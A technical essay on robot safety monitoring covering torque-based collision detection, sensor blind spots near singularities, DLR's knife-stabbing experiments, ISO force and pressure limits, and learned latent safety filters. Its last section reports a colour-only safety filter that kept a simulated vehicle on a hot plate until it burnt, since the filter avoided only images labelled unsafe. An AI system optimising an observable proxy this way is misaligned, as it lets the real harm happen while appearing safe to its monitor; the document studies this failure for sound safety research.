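The detector is less useful against a fast blow. When the arm struck the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s, contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the estimated torque did not begin to rise until about 5 milliseconds after the force did. A slow squeeze leaves more time to react, but only if the residual rises.

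Some residuals miss more contacts than others, even with the same sensors. Haddadin and colleagues also tested a simpler energy observer, which estimates only the power that external forces deliver to the arm. Power is zero when nothing moves, so this detector missed a gradually increasing push on the arm at rest. It also missed a strong vertical force while the arm moved horizontally.

### Which forces reach the joints

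The momentum observer recovers τ_ext, but a person's injury depends on the contact force F_ext. The two are related by

τ_ext = J_cᵀF_ext.

The contact Jacobian, J_c, is a matrix that converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point. Its transpose, J_cᵀ, converts a force at that point into joint torques, because the power delivered at the contact must equal the power delivered at the joints.

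A force in the null space of J_cᵀ produces zero torque at every joint. The joints cannot move the contact point along such a force, so the links and bearings carry the load to the base. The residual is then the same as it would be without contact. By the equal-readings argument, every formula over r₁ and r₂ gives the same verdict in both cases.

For an arm that moves in a plane, the equation gives each joint torque as the force multiplied by the distance from that joint's axis to the force's line of action. Joints beyond the point of contact carry no torque from the force. So a 200 N push, roughly the weight of 20 kg, satisfies the 10 Nm rule whenever its line of action passes within 5 cm of the axis of every joint between the contact and the base.

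An arm has two links, each 0.5 m long, and its elbow is bent 10 degrees from straight. Someone is trapped between the tip and a wall, and the contact force on the tip is 200 N along the line from shoulder to tip. This line passes through the shoulder axis, so the shoulder torque is 0 Nm. It passes 4.4 cm from the elbow axis, so the elbow torque is about 8.7 Nm. The rule holds, with a robustness of about 1.3 Nm.

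If the arm is straight and the same force acts sideways at the tip, the torques are 200 Nm at the shoulder and 100 Nm at the elbow. The robustness is then −190 Nm. The next table shows how the effect of a push along the line from shoulder to tip depends on the elbow's bend.

| Elbow bend | Distance from elbow axis to line of force | Elbow torque from 200 N | Force at which the elbow reaches 10 Nm |
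|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 35.4 cm | 70.7 Nm | 28 N |
| 30° | 12.9 cm | 25.9 Nm | 77 N |
| 10° | 4.4 cm | 8.7 Nm | 229 N |
| 5° | 2.2 cm | 4.4 Nm | 459 N |
| 0° | 0 cm | 0 Nm | Never |

Robustness can also rank a gentle push as closer to a violation than a hard one. With the elbow at 10 degrees, a 9 N push at right angles to the line from shoulder to tip produces a torque of 9 Nm at the shoulder and a robustness of about 1 Nm, which is lower than the robustness for the 200 N push.

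The largest push at the tip that the rule permits in this position is about 344 N, directed less than 2 degrees away from the line from shoulder to tip. The torques then reach 10 Nm at the shoulder and 10 Nm in the opposite direction at the elbow.

Bending the elbow does not help detect contact close to the shoulder. A 200 N force at right angles to the upper arm, 4 cm from the shoulder axis, produces a torque of 8 Nm at the shoulder and none at the elbow. A 16 N nudge at the far end of the upper arm produces the same readings. Lowering the shoulder limit below 8 Nm to catch the 200 N contact therefore also makes the arm stop for the nudge.

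*Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (Galbally and Jorda, 2018) reports this ambiguity in a simulated four-joint planar arm. Its analytical method needs at least three joint sensors between the contact and the base to find both the force and the location of the contact. The paper also tests a particle filter, which keeps a set of candidate contact points and favours those that best fit the torques. The filter worked well for contact on the fourth link. For contact on the second link, the candidates drifted back and forth along the side of the link, and the estimated force changed with them, because each of these combinations of location and force fit the torques equally well.

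### Why a nearly straight arm can press hardest

The short lever that makes a large force register as little torque at the elbow sensor also lets a small elbow torque produce a large force. With the elbow bent 90 degrees from straight, a 100 Nm elbow motor can press with about 283 N along the line from shoulder to tip. At 10 degrees, the same motor can press with almost 2,300 N. The theoretical force grows without limit as the arm straightens, although in practice something bends or breaks first.

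Engineers call the straight position a singularity because the tip can no longer move in one direction, here outwards along the arm. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger studied what happens when a slowly moving arm near this position presses on a person's head and the head cannot move away. They calculated these clamping forces rather than measuring them. For free impacts, they had measured very low injury values in crash-test dummy experiments with an earlier version of the Lightweight Robot at up to 2 m/s.

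For each position, they used the maximum torque of every joint to calculate the largest force the arm could exert in the relevant direction. They modelled the upper jaw as a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m that breaks at 660 N, so the bone fractures once the arm has pushed it in by 6.6 mm. Without collision detection, fracture was possible if contact began within about 27 cm of the fully stretched position.

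They then added a detector with thresholds at 5% of the maximum torques. The same matrix converts both sets of torques into forces, so the smallest detectable force is 5% of the maximum force in every position. The detector reduced the dangerous region from 27 cm to about 2 cm. Within those 2 cm, the smallest detectable force is more than the jaw can withstand, so an STL rule with the same thresholds would remain satisfied until the bone broke.

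The 2 cm figure assumes perfect detection and an arm that stops instantly. A real arm moves a little further after the alarm, and at this stiffness each extra millimetre adds 100 N. The calculation also covers only one kind of arm and a simplified jaw, but the lever effect applies to any arm that straightens in this way, including the 13.5 kg Lightweight Robot. That robot did well in the free-impact tests, but its low weight, which makes a blow less dangerous, does not limit the force of a slow squeeze.

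### Finding the directions that lack a sensor

A seven-joint arm can lose sensing in positions that are harder to recognise than a straight elbow. Wong and Suleiman (2023), in *Sensor Observability Analysis for Maximizing Task-Space Observability of Articulated Robots*, propose an index for finding them. For each sensor, they calculate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well it lines up with each direction of force and torque at the end of the arm. They ignore signs and, in one version, add the values over all sensors to get a total sⱼ for each direction j. The index o is the product of these totals. If o is zero, at least one direction has no sensor that responds to it.

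For the two-link arm with its elbow at 10 degrees, the total is 0.26 for forces parallel to the upper arm and 1.98 for forces across it. With the arm straight, the totals are 0 and 2.

Wong and Suleiman tested the idea on Baxter, a two-armed robot with seven joints in each arm. They attached a separate force sensor to the end of one arm and pushed in the x direction, then in y, then in x again. In an ordinary position, the force estimated from the robot's joint sensors showed all three pushes. In a position where the index was zero, the estimate showed the push in y but neither push in x, although the attached sensor recorded both.

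Wong and Suleiman point out that, with a torque sensor at every joint, checking whether J_cᵀ has a null space is not enough to identify missing sensing. A null space can mean that no sensor responds to some direction, or that a force and a twist cancel each other at the joints.

The two-link arm shows how such cancellation works. Suppose someone's forearm is wedged in the gripper and exerts both a force and a twist on it. With the elbow at 10 degrees, a 200 N force parallel to the upper arm would alone produce a torque of 17.4 Nm at each joint. An opposite twist of 17.4 Nm would bring both readings to zero. The index correctly indicates no missing sensor, because each joint has a sensor that responds to the force and o is not zero.

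But a monitor receives only the sum, and zero torque satisfies the rule whatever its cause. So a designer should use the index to decide where to add a sensor, but still needs the null space to determine whether a harmful contact can satisfy a formula.

The basic index also leaves out the length of the lever. It gives the contact 4 cm from the shoulder the maximum score for sideways force, although 200 N there produces only 8 Nm. Wong and Suleiman handle weak signals with a separate threshold, the sensor's noise divided by the smallest quantity it must detect. A force sensor with 0.5 N of noise that must detect 10 N needs an alignment with the force of at least 0.05, so it fails only when the force is within about 3 degrees of perpendicular to the sensor's axis.

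When an arm has more joints than its task requires, it can sometimes regain its ability to sense forces in a given direction by changing its posture. In another Baxter experiment, Wong and Suleiman discarded the readings from joint 4, the only ones that responded to forces in x in the starting position. The arm then began moving to a posture with a higher index. The estimate started to show forces in x after 0.4 seconds and matched the reference after 4.2 seconds. This delay is acceptable before a person comes near, but too long once someone is trapped, when moving the arm could also make the injury worse.

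### What each remedy makes visible

Five 200 N contacts on the two-link arm show what a designer gains from additional sensors. All five satisfy the 10 Nm rule. The last column gives the force that a sensor under the shoulder would register after software subtracted the forces from the arm's own weight and motion.

| Contact | Shoulder torque | Elbow torque | Force at the base |
|---|---|---|---|
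| Push from tip towards shoulder, elbow bent 10° | 0 Nm | 8.7 Nm | 200 N |
| Push along a straight arm | 0 Nm | 0 Nm | 200 N |
| Push on the upper arm, 4 cm from the shoulder axis | 8 Nm | 0 Nm | 200 N |
| Hand caught in the fold of the elbow, 4 cm from its axis | 0 Nm | 8 Nm | 0 N |
| Finger squeezed between the gripper's jaws | 0 Nm | 0 Nm | 0 N |

More accurate joint sensors would allow a lower limit. At 1 Nm, the rule would catch every contact in the table except the push along a straight arm and the squeezed finger. It would also stop the arm for a 2 N touch at the end of the upper arm.

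A wrist sensor measures force directly, whether the arm is bent or straight. Shan and colleagues reviewed 53 learned methods that use force or touch. Nearly half take the force and torque at the end of the arm as an input, and about a fifth take joint torque. But a wrist sensor does not register contact on the links behind it, so it would detect the two pushes at the tip and none of the other three contacts.

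A force/torque sensor at the base covers more of the arm. Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, added one at the hip of a two-joint robot leg. Contact in a plane has three unknowns (two force components and the position along the link), but two joints supply only two torque readings. The hip sensor adds two force readings and one torque reading, which is enough to solve for all three unknowns.

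The hardware tests used a fixed two-joint arm with weights of 0.05 to 0.5 kg hung at known places. The typical error was 4 to 9 mm in position and less than 0.2 N in force. A leg with a moving body was tested only in simulation, so the method's performance on a walking robot is still unknown.

Their software, however, uses the hip sensor only after a joint residual crosses its threshold. A push along a perfectly straight leg leaves both residuals at zero, so the calculation never starts, even though the hip sensor registers the full force. With the threshold of 0.06 in their simulations, a 200 N push goes undetected only if its line of action passes within 0.3 mm of both joint axes. With the 9 Nm thresholds that Haddadin and colleagues used at the Lightweight Robot's first two joints, this distance would be 4.5 cm.

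A designer can close this gap by adding a predicate for the external force at the base, F_b. The first three contacts in the table violate the rule G_[0,60](|F_b| ≤ 50), where the 50 N limit is again only illustrative. The rule also distinguishes the 200 N contact near the shoulder from the 16 N nudge, which no formula about joint torques could do.

A six-axis force/torque sensor at the base would still miss the two pinches. A hand caught in the robot's elbow pushes the upper arm and the forearm in opposite directions with equal force, so the sensor measures no net force. The same happens with a finger caught between the jaws of the gripper. These sensors also cost money and take up space, and Wong and Suleiman note that many cheaper robots do not have them.

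DLR's SARA arm carries several such sensors in a redundant arrangement. Iskandar, Eiberger and colleagues (2021) combined the sensor readings with a momentum observer in *Collision Detection, Identification, and Localization on the DLR SARA Robot*. They report force estimates that have no singularities and do not depend on the arm's position, and they located several simultaneous contacts in experiments. This removes the straight-arm problem but requires more high-resolution sensors. Detecting a finger squeezed between the jaws would still require a sensor in the gripper itself.

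Robot skin, a covering of many small touch sensors, could register both kinds of pinch if it extended into the elbow fold and over the jaws. It also shows where a contact is, which joint torques often cannot. Galbally and Jorda called skin ideal in theory but found no commercial product that was both reliable and affordable, so skin was usually used only on robot hands. Seven years later, Grinberg and Ding still objected that skins often update slowly, and that covering several links requires large arrays that are too fragile for the impacts legged robots undergo. Even a skin that covered the whole robot would not cover an object held in the gripper.

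The simplest remedy is to limit the elbow's bend, q₂, which the arm already measures. The rule G_[0,60](q₂ ≥ 30°) keeps the arm away from its straight position. The largest push at the tip that the 10 Nm rule permits then falls from about 344 N, at a bend of 10 degrees, to 116 N. The arm loses 3.4 cm of its 1 m reach and can no longer pass through the straight position to bend the other way. In the clamping study, Haddadin and colleagues judged that keeping their arm out of the dangerous region would not significantly limit its usual applications.

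A formula about q₂ keeps the arm in positions where the torque readings give more information about contact, though the formula itself adds none. A second limit could stop the elbow from folding tightly enough to trap a hand. Neither limit helps with contact near the shoulder or with a finger in the gripper. A rule about the elbow may also fail on an arm whose sensors are elsewhere. In a simulation by Wong and Suleiman, a three-joint arm with force sensors in its links lost sensing in one direction while it could still move in every direction.

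All these remedies depend on working sensors and software. Lens (2012) therefore recommends considering low-power motors, which limit the force of an arm even when nothing detects the contact. Such motors also reduce how much the arm can lift, and they do not remove the lever effect. An elbow motor of only 10 Nm can still press with 229 N when the elbow is bent by 10 degrees.

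## A knife or screwdriver in the robot's gripper

In an experiment at DLR, a robot arm pushed a kitchen knife 35 mm into a block of silicone with a force of 220 N. The knife approached at 0.25 m/s, the speed that the wrist formula permits next to a person.

### The DLR experiments with sharp tools

Robotics researchers had mostly studied blunt impacts when *Soft-tissue injury in robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2010) reported tests of sharp tools on biological tissue. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues published a longer article, *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, in 2011. They used the Lightweight Robot III, a 14 kg arm with a reach of 1.1 m, and five tools: a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. They glued each tool into a rigid mounting so that nothing would give way and soften the contact. A knife in an ordinary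 gripper might slip or twist, which would probably reduce the force.

For the silicone test, they switched off the arm's collision response and commanded it to move the kitchen knife to a point 8 cm inside the block. The knife stopped at 35 mm. Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen* gives the depth as about an inch and a half (38 mm), which is consistent with the article's figure, allowing for rounding. According to the same report, the knife stopped only because of a low-level mechanism meant to protect the arm from damage. A chest wound that deep could reach the heart.

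Most of the energy that pushed the knife 35 mm into the silicone must have come from the motors after the blade made contact. If the whole 14 kg arm moved at 0.25 m/s, its kinetic energy would be only 0.44 J. Pushing the knife in took about 3.9 J, assuming the force rose steadily from zero to 220 N over the 35 mm. The arm was under position control, in which the motors keep driving towards the commanded point and push harder when something holds the arm back. A speed limit does little to limit this force, because the blade is already slowing down.

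Haddadin and his co-workers then repeated tests with collision detection, which relied on the joint torque sensors. A force sensor in the wrist recorded the contact force, but the detector did not use its readings. The table combines their results with those in Live Science and in another press report, *Researchers study knife-wielding robots* (2010).

| Target | Collision detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
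| Silicone, kitchen knife | Off | 35 mm deep, at 220 N |
| Silicone, kitchen knife | On | Less than about 6 mm deep |
| Pig's leg, various tools | Off | Some wounds deep enough to kill a person |
| Pig's leg, various tools | On | Shallower cuts, and sometimes none |
| Volunteer's arm, knife | On | A scratch, and only at about 0.75 m/s |

The volunteer was Haddadin himself. He held his arm in the air above a table, where the knife could push it aside, so the result is little evidence of what would happen to an arm resting on the table.

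Detection worked well because a stab is slow. At 0.25 m/s, a blade takes at least 140 milliseconds to go 35 mm deep, whereas the blow to the dummy's head at 2 m/s lasted about 10 milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues point out that a robot has time to stop during a stab, which can be lethal, but cannot react in time to a blunt impact at up to 2 m/s, which poses little risk to someone who is free to move.

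### The wrist formula during a stab

The DLR arm ran no STL monitor, but we can work out whether the wrist formula would have held if the target had been a person. This assumes that the blade extends 20 cm beyond the point on the wrist from which software measures d. The speed in the middle row is a guess, and the other values follow from the test.

| Moment | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 0.5 | 0.25 − v | Larger of the two |
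|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip touches the skin | 0.200 | 0.25 | −0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Tip is 20 mm deep | 0.180 | 0.15 | −0.320 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tip stops, 35 mm deep | 0.165 | 0 | −0.335 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The robustness of the stab is 0, the lowest value in the last column. Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as satisfaction. If a designer required a positive value instead, a stab at 0.24 m/s would still pass. The margin is largest when the knife is deepest, because the wrist has stopped by then.

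A rule about joint torques would do better here. A force of 220 N violates the 10 Nm rule unless its line of action passes within about 4.5 cm of every joint axis. But the torque rule was written for bare links and grippers, and a sharp tool can break the skin with far less than 220 N.

### The same force on a smaller area

Pressure is force divided by contact area. A force of 220 N produces 220 N/cm² over an area of 1 cm², but 22,000 N/cm² over 1 mm², roughly the size of a blunt knife point. The higher figure applies only to the first moment of contact, when the skin gives way. Once the blade is inside, the force spreads along its sides.

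Industrial safety rules set separate limits for force and pressure. Pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force limits for contact over a large area, such as with the side of the arm, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee. The second edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the safety standard for industrial robot applications, includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. The standard also distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which a body part is clamped, from transient contact, in which the robot only pushes it aside.

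As an STL formula, a pair of such limits might read

G_[0,60](F ≤ 150 ∧ F/A ≤ 200),

where F is the contact force in newtons and A the contact area in cm². Both limits are illustrative and do not come from the standard. Which one matters depends on the area.

| Contact area | Pressure from 220 N | Largest force that satisfies both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm² | 22 N/cm² | 150 N |
| 1 cm² | 220 N/cm² | 150 N |
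| 0.1 cm² | 2,200 N/cm² | 20 N |
| 0.01 cm² (1 mm²) | 22,000 N/cm² | 2 N |

Joint torque sensors cannot realistically enforce the limit in the last row. A force of 2 N needs a lever arm of almost 0.9 m, several times the length of the knife, to reach even the lowest of the Lightweight Robot's thresholds, 1.75 Nm.

The formula also needs the contact area A, which neither a joint sensor nor a wrist sensor measures. If a screwdriver presses on someone with the same force along the same line, each sensor gives the same reading whether the tip or the handle makes contact. Any formula over those readings therefore gives the same verdict for a puncture as for a bruise. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing test procedures often assume a fixed area, such as 1 cm². Assuming 1 cm² for a knife point of 1 mm² makes the calculated pressure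 a hundred times too low.

The injury data in the standard come from blunt impacts and do not extend to edged or pointed objects. Umbreit is right that pressure is the better quantity for a sharp edge, but a pressure limit derived from blunt contacts may be wrong for a blade, which injures by cutting. A designer can't find the right limit by writing the formula more carefully.

ISO asks for the whole arrangement to be assessed, which the wrist formula does not do. Under the standard, a robot application includes the robot, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that is safe near people when fitted with a padded gripper may not be safe when it holds a screwdriver. The standard has clauses on the shape and surfaces of end-effectors (the grippers and tools at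 the end of an arm), the payload and the position of the tool's tip.

### The blade reaches past the wrist

A tool also moves the point where the robot would touch a person. If a 20 cm blade points at someone, its tip is only 30 cm away from them when the wrist formula first limits the speed. To give the tip the same clearance as a bare wrist, an arm moving at 1 m/s must start braking when its wrist is about 0.8 m from a stationary person, instead of 0.6 m.

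The tip can also move faster than the wrist. If the wrist stays still while the gripper turns at 2 radians per second (about 115 degrees per second), a tip 20 cm from the axis moves sideways at 0.4 m/s. The formula holds with a margin of at least 0.25 because the wrist's speed is zero. If the wrist also moves at 0.25 m/s in the same direction, the tip reaches 0.65 m/s and the formula still holds.

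The arm's own joint sensors are enough to correct this, provided that the tool's dimensions are known. Let p be the position of the wrist, R the orientation of the gripper, and ℓ the vector from the wrist to the tip, measured relative to the gripper. Then

p_tip = p + Rℓ and v_tip = v_wrist + ω × Rℓ,

where v_wrist is the wrist's velocity as a vector and ω is the rate at which the gripper turns. Software calculates every term except ℓ from the joint angles and their rates of change. The designer can then replace d and v in the wrist formula with the distance and speed of the tip. For a knife, the distance should run from the nearest point on the blade, since someone standing beside the edge may be in more danger than someone in front of the tip.

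Engineers enter ℓ as a setting, so nothing indicates when the value is wrong. Suppose someone replaces a tool that extends 5 cm with a knife that extends 20 cm and forgets to update ℓ. When the real tip is 0.4 m from a person in front of it, the software calculates 0.55 m, and the formula permits any speed.

### Building injury data into the controller

*On making robots understand safety* (2012) relates a robot's mass, its speed and the shape of the part that strikes someone to the medical severity of the injury. A motion supervisor then uses this relation to limit the robot's speed. The mass here is the reflected inertia, the mass a person would feel at the point of impact, which changes with the arm's posture and direction of motion. Mansfeld (2022) pursues the same aim in *Safety Awareness for Rigid and Elastic Joint Robots*, for arms with stiff joints and arms with springy ones.

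A supervisor of this kind can be no more reliable than its injury data, and data on sharp contact are scarce. Kirschner and colleagues add data from 1,080 impacts on pigs' front paws, which stood in for human hands. A pendulum carrying one of three aluminium shapes swung into a paw mounted on a second pendulum, which could recoil as a person's arm would. The shapes were a wedge and an edge, each with a 90-degree angle, and a sheet 1.6 mm thick. The striking pendulum had an effective mass of 1.4 to 9.5 kg, moved at 1 to 2 m/s and hit the paw at an angle of 45 or 70 degrees.

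The tests caused 107 skin cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. With the heavier of two simulated human arms, they caused no cuts or abrasions at energies below 0.78 J for the edge, 1.10 J for the sheet and 2.68 J for the wedge. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so each threshold E gives a speed limit of √(2E/m) for a reflected mass m.

| Shape | Energy threshold | Speed limit at 2 kg | At 5 kg | At 10 kg |
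|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.78 J | 0.88 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| Sheet | 1.10 J | 1.05 m/s | 0.66 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Wedge | 2.68 J | 1.64 m/s | 1.04 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

An STL formula can require the tip's speed to stay below the limit for its current mass and shape whenever someone is within reach. This rule would be better than a fixed limit on the wrist's speed because it depends on what the robot holds and how the arm is positioned.

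These speeds are too high for general use, however. Kirschner and colleagues compared their results with earlier tests and found that the energy limit was more than twice as high for glancing blows as for perpendicular ones. For a perpendicular blow with the edge and a reflected mass of 5 kg, the speed limit would fall below 0.40 m/s. The edge made some cuts even at the lowest mass and speed they tried, so its threshold needs further tests at lower energies. No one has tested these shapes on human tissue, and Kirschner and colleagues expect human skin to be no tougher than a pig's. They warn that each threshold holds only for a comparable contact surface. None of the three shapes was a knife, and a sharpened blade presumably needs less energy to cut.

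The thresholds also apply only to a single blow to a hand that can recoil. At 0.25 m/s, a reflected mass of 10 kg carries 0.31 J, which is below every threshold in the table. The knife in the silicone test was just as slow, but it went 35 mm deep because the block could not move away and the motors kept pushing. A speed limit based on injury data therefore needs a second rule that stops the motors after contact, and that rule works only if the robot detects the contact.

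### Adding a signal for the held object

The obvious repair is to give the monitor a signal for what the robot is holding. Let s be 1 when the robot holds something sharp and 0 otherwise. The rule

G_[0,60](s ≤ 0.5 ∨ d ≥ 1)

then keeps the wrist at least a metre from everyone while the robot carries a knife.

In a factory cell with one permanent tool, s is a constant that an engineer sets once. If the arm changes tools automatically, the docking mechanism can report which tool is attached. A household robot would more likely rely on a program that classifies camera images. It could also use the instruction it received, such as "chop the carrots", but it may have picked up a different object from the one intended. The object's weight and the width of the jaw opening also provide some evidence, but a table knife and a spoon can match on both.

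If the classifier labels a knife as a spatula, s stays at 0 and the rule holds with a margin of 0.5 at any distance, even with the blade against someone's neck. The rule is vacuously satisfied, meaning that it counts as satisfied because its condition never registers as true. A real spatula would also produce a robustness value of 0.5, so the error can't be detected from that value.

Even a low error rate leads to regular mistakes when a robot handles many objects. Suppose a robot picks up 200 objects a day, of which 10 are sharp, and its classifier mislabels 1% of the sharp objects and 1% of the harmless ones. It will miss a sharp object about once every ten days and treat about two harmless ones a day as sharp. A more cautious setting might miss only one sharp object in a thousand but wrongly flag 20% of the harmless ones. The robot would then miss a sharp object about once every hundred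 days, but make 38 unnecessary detours a day.

A correct label can also go out of date. A drinking glass is blunt when the robot picks it up, but if it breaks against the tap, the robot is holding a shard. s remains 0 unless the classifier runs again with the broken edge in the camera's view.

Cutting is a further problem because the knife is supposed to meet resistance. Live Science notes that the DLR detector could not distinguish slicing a tomato from hitting something that had rolled onto the chopping board. If a designer relaxes the torque limit during cutting, the monitor may accept the readings produced by a finger under the blade, but if the limit stays low, the robot may stop whenever it cuts a carrot. Haddadin and his co-authors suggested using cameras to track people nearby. This would give the monitor a signal for the finger, but the signal would depend on another classifier that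 can be wrong.

### Fixed tools and arbitrary objects

When a screwdriver is bolted to a factory robot, an engineer can measure the tip's length and shape, calculate the reflected mass along the programmed path, and test the contact before anyone works beside the robot. The engineer also assesses the task program, so the list of objects is complete until someone changes the program.

A learned policy that follows natural-language instructions has no such list. It may pick up a bread knife, a skewer or a broken plate, each with its own length, shape and weight. How the object extends from the gripper also depends on the grasp. A knife held by the handle extends forwards, while one held by the middle of the blade extends to both sides. The robot therefore has to use its perception to determine the vector ℓ and the energy threshold every time it picks something up.

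The ISO industrial standard gives limited help with such a robot. It excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access. Even in a factory, it covers misuse only where the integrator, the company that builds the application, could reasonably foresee it. Foreseeing every object that a general-purpose policy might pick up is a much larger task than foreseeing how a worker might misuse one screwdriver.

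A designer can treat every unknown object as sharp and long instead of relying on its label. If the robot may pick up objects up to 60 cm long, its wrist has to slow down 1.1 m from the nearest person to give the far end of the object the same half-metre of clearance. This rule protects against mistakes about length and shape, as long as no object exceeds 60 cm. However, it also makes the robot slow in any kitchen where someone else is cooking, and prevents it from handing anyone a spoon at normal speed.

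A narrower solution is to keep knives in a rack that only the robot can unlock. A switch in each slot sets s to 1 when the knife leaves and back to 0 when it returns, and the slot identifies the blade, so ℓ is known too. This makes the kitchen more like the factory cell, and the rule no longer needs the image classifier for those knives. The rack doesn't help with a knife that someone has left in the sink. In 2010 the DLR researchers still had reservations about ever letting household robots use bladed tools, according to *Researchers study knife-wielding robots*.

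## A cooking robot that cannot measure heat

Hot wax can burn someone however slowly a robot moves it, so rules about speed and torque give little protection. The missing rule is short:

G_[0,60](T ≤ 72),

where T is the temperature of the wax in degrees Celsius. Its robustness is the lowest value of 72 − T during the minute. But many robots have only colour cameras, which do not measure T, so their software would have to guess it from the look of the wax.

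The 72 °C limit comes from an experiment in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and each learned safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filters' training labels expressed the requirement in the formula above, but the filters were not STL monitors and contained no formula or variable T.

### How a latent safety filter works

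A latent world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a robot's surroundings will change. It compresses what the sensors record into a list of numbers, called the latent state z, and predicts how z changes with each action. In the wax experiment, z had 544 entries. The model has four parts:

1. The encoder computes z from the newest image and the model's previous prediction.
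2. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state, z′, from z and an action.
3. The decoder reconstructs the image from z. Training penalises poor reconstructions, so z has to retain much of what the image shows.
4. The failure classifier computes a number ℓ(z), which should be negative when the robot has failed. It learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe.

Engineers do not choose which physical quantities z represents. If temperature does not affect the images, reconstructing them does not require z to include it.

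Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter on such a model, for failures that are hard to describe by hand, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The filter assigns each latent state a value V. Without a discount factor and randomness, the definition is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)},

so V(z) is the lowest ℓ from now on, if the robot takes the best available actions. The robustness of "always" is also a lowest value over time. A V(z) of at least zero therefore means that, according to the model, some sequence of actions keeps ℓ(z) ≥ 0 true for good.

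Trial and error inside the model's predictions trains both V and a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value. In the wax experiment, the fallback took over whenever the next planned action would have lowered V to 0.3 or less. This is a kind of shield, but its predicate is the output of a classifier, so an engineer can't read off which temperature it enforces.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) state in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that this design assumes the observation alone is enough to identify a failure. That is reasonable when a bag's contents are lying on the table. Kim and colleagues chose heat because a colour camera might not satisfy the assumption.

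### Seventeen pans left on the hot plate

To collect training data, operators steered the arm through 180 recordings in which it could only move up and down. A colour camera and an infrared camera recorded the pan. The infrared images represented temperatures from 57 to 77 °C as brightness from 0 to 1. A moment counted as unsafe when the average brightness of the wax exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to 72 °C.

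With the infrared camera, a monitor could therefore evaluate the formula by computing T = 57 + 20b, where b is the average brightness. But T is an average. If half the wax is at 66 °C and half is at 76 °C, T is 71 °C and the formula holds, although half the wax is too hot.

In the test, the task policy only held the pan over the hot plate, and each filter had 20 trials. The temperatures in the table are converted from the brightness values that Kim and colleagues report.

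| Filter | Trials in which it lifted the pan | Average temperature when it took over | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 68.7 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 70.9 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Colour only, but trained with infrared | 20 of 20 | 67.4 °C | 4.2 °C |

The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. Its difference from the other filters is too large to be chance, even with only twenty trials. The 95% confidence interval for the lift rate is 4% to 39% for this filter and 80% to 100% for each of the others. Kim and colleagues saved each filter repeatedly during training and used the version that performed best, so a poorly chosen version did not cause the difference.

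The colour-only filter took over from the task policy at about 69 °C on average, but its fallback policy then left the pan where it was. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the colour-only world model incorrectly predicts whether lifting the pan will end in failure. Such predictions give the fallback policy no training signal that favours lifting.

An engineer writing a shield by hand could avoid this particular mistake by specifying that the robot lifts the pan in response to an alarm. The timing would still depend on the colour camera. One standard deviation above the average takeover temperature is about 75 °C, so some alarms may well have come too late.

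A clock can sometimes replace the thermometer. Suppose the wax starts at no more than 60 °C and the plate warms it by at most 2 °C a minute. A rule that the pan must leave the plate within six minutes then keeps the wax at or below 72 °C without any camera. As with the tank that had no level sensor, the designer has to assume the worst case, so wax that started at 40 °C comes off the plate long before it needs to.

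### Why the policy stayed on the hot plate in simulation

Kim and colleagues also simulated a small vehicle that can drive onto a circular hot plate. Its heat, h, ranges from 0 to 1, rising on the plate and falling elsewhere. The vehicle fails if h exceeds 0.8. A hotter vehicle looks brighter in the infrared images. In the colour images, overheating becomes visible only after the vehicle has left the plate, and the burn stays visible even when the vehicle cools. Kim and colleagues compare this to toast whose burnt side can be seen only when someone turns it over.

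They trained one filter on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, using 4,000 simulated runs with random controls. They then placed the vehicle on the plate, cool and at rest. It could have driven off from the centre in about three quarters of a second. With the infrared-equipped filter, the vehicle accelerated and left the plate before overheating. With the colour-only filter, the vehicle was kept on the plate until it burnt.

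To see why, let m be a signal that is 1 when the colour image shows a burn and 0 otherwise. The colour-only filter in effect enforced a rule about m instead of h.

| What the vehicle does | Does G(h ≤ 0.8) hold? | Does G(m ≤ 0.5) hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the plate in time | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves after overheating | No | No |
| Stays on the plate and overheats | No | Yes |

A cool vehicle and a burning one look the same colour on the plate, so the world model cannot reliably tell whether there is still time to leave. It predicts that driving off may lead to an image of a burnt vehicle, while staying never does. Staying therefore has the higher value, even though it guarantees the damage.

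The policy avoided the images that its classifier had learned to label unsafe, and on this hot plate those images appear only when the vehicle leaves. This happened even though nothing in the training rewarded concealment and the vehicle did nothing to the camera. The same can happen wherever the action that would prevent a harm also reveals whether it has already occurred. A shield that enforced G(m ≤ 0.5) without error could also keep the vehicle on the plate.

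Adding memory only partly helps. A model that remembers how long the vehicle has been on the plate can put a lower limit on its temperature. But the training runs started at random temperatures, and a vehicle that starts hot has less time on the plate than one that starts cool.

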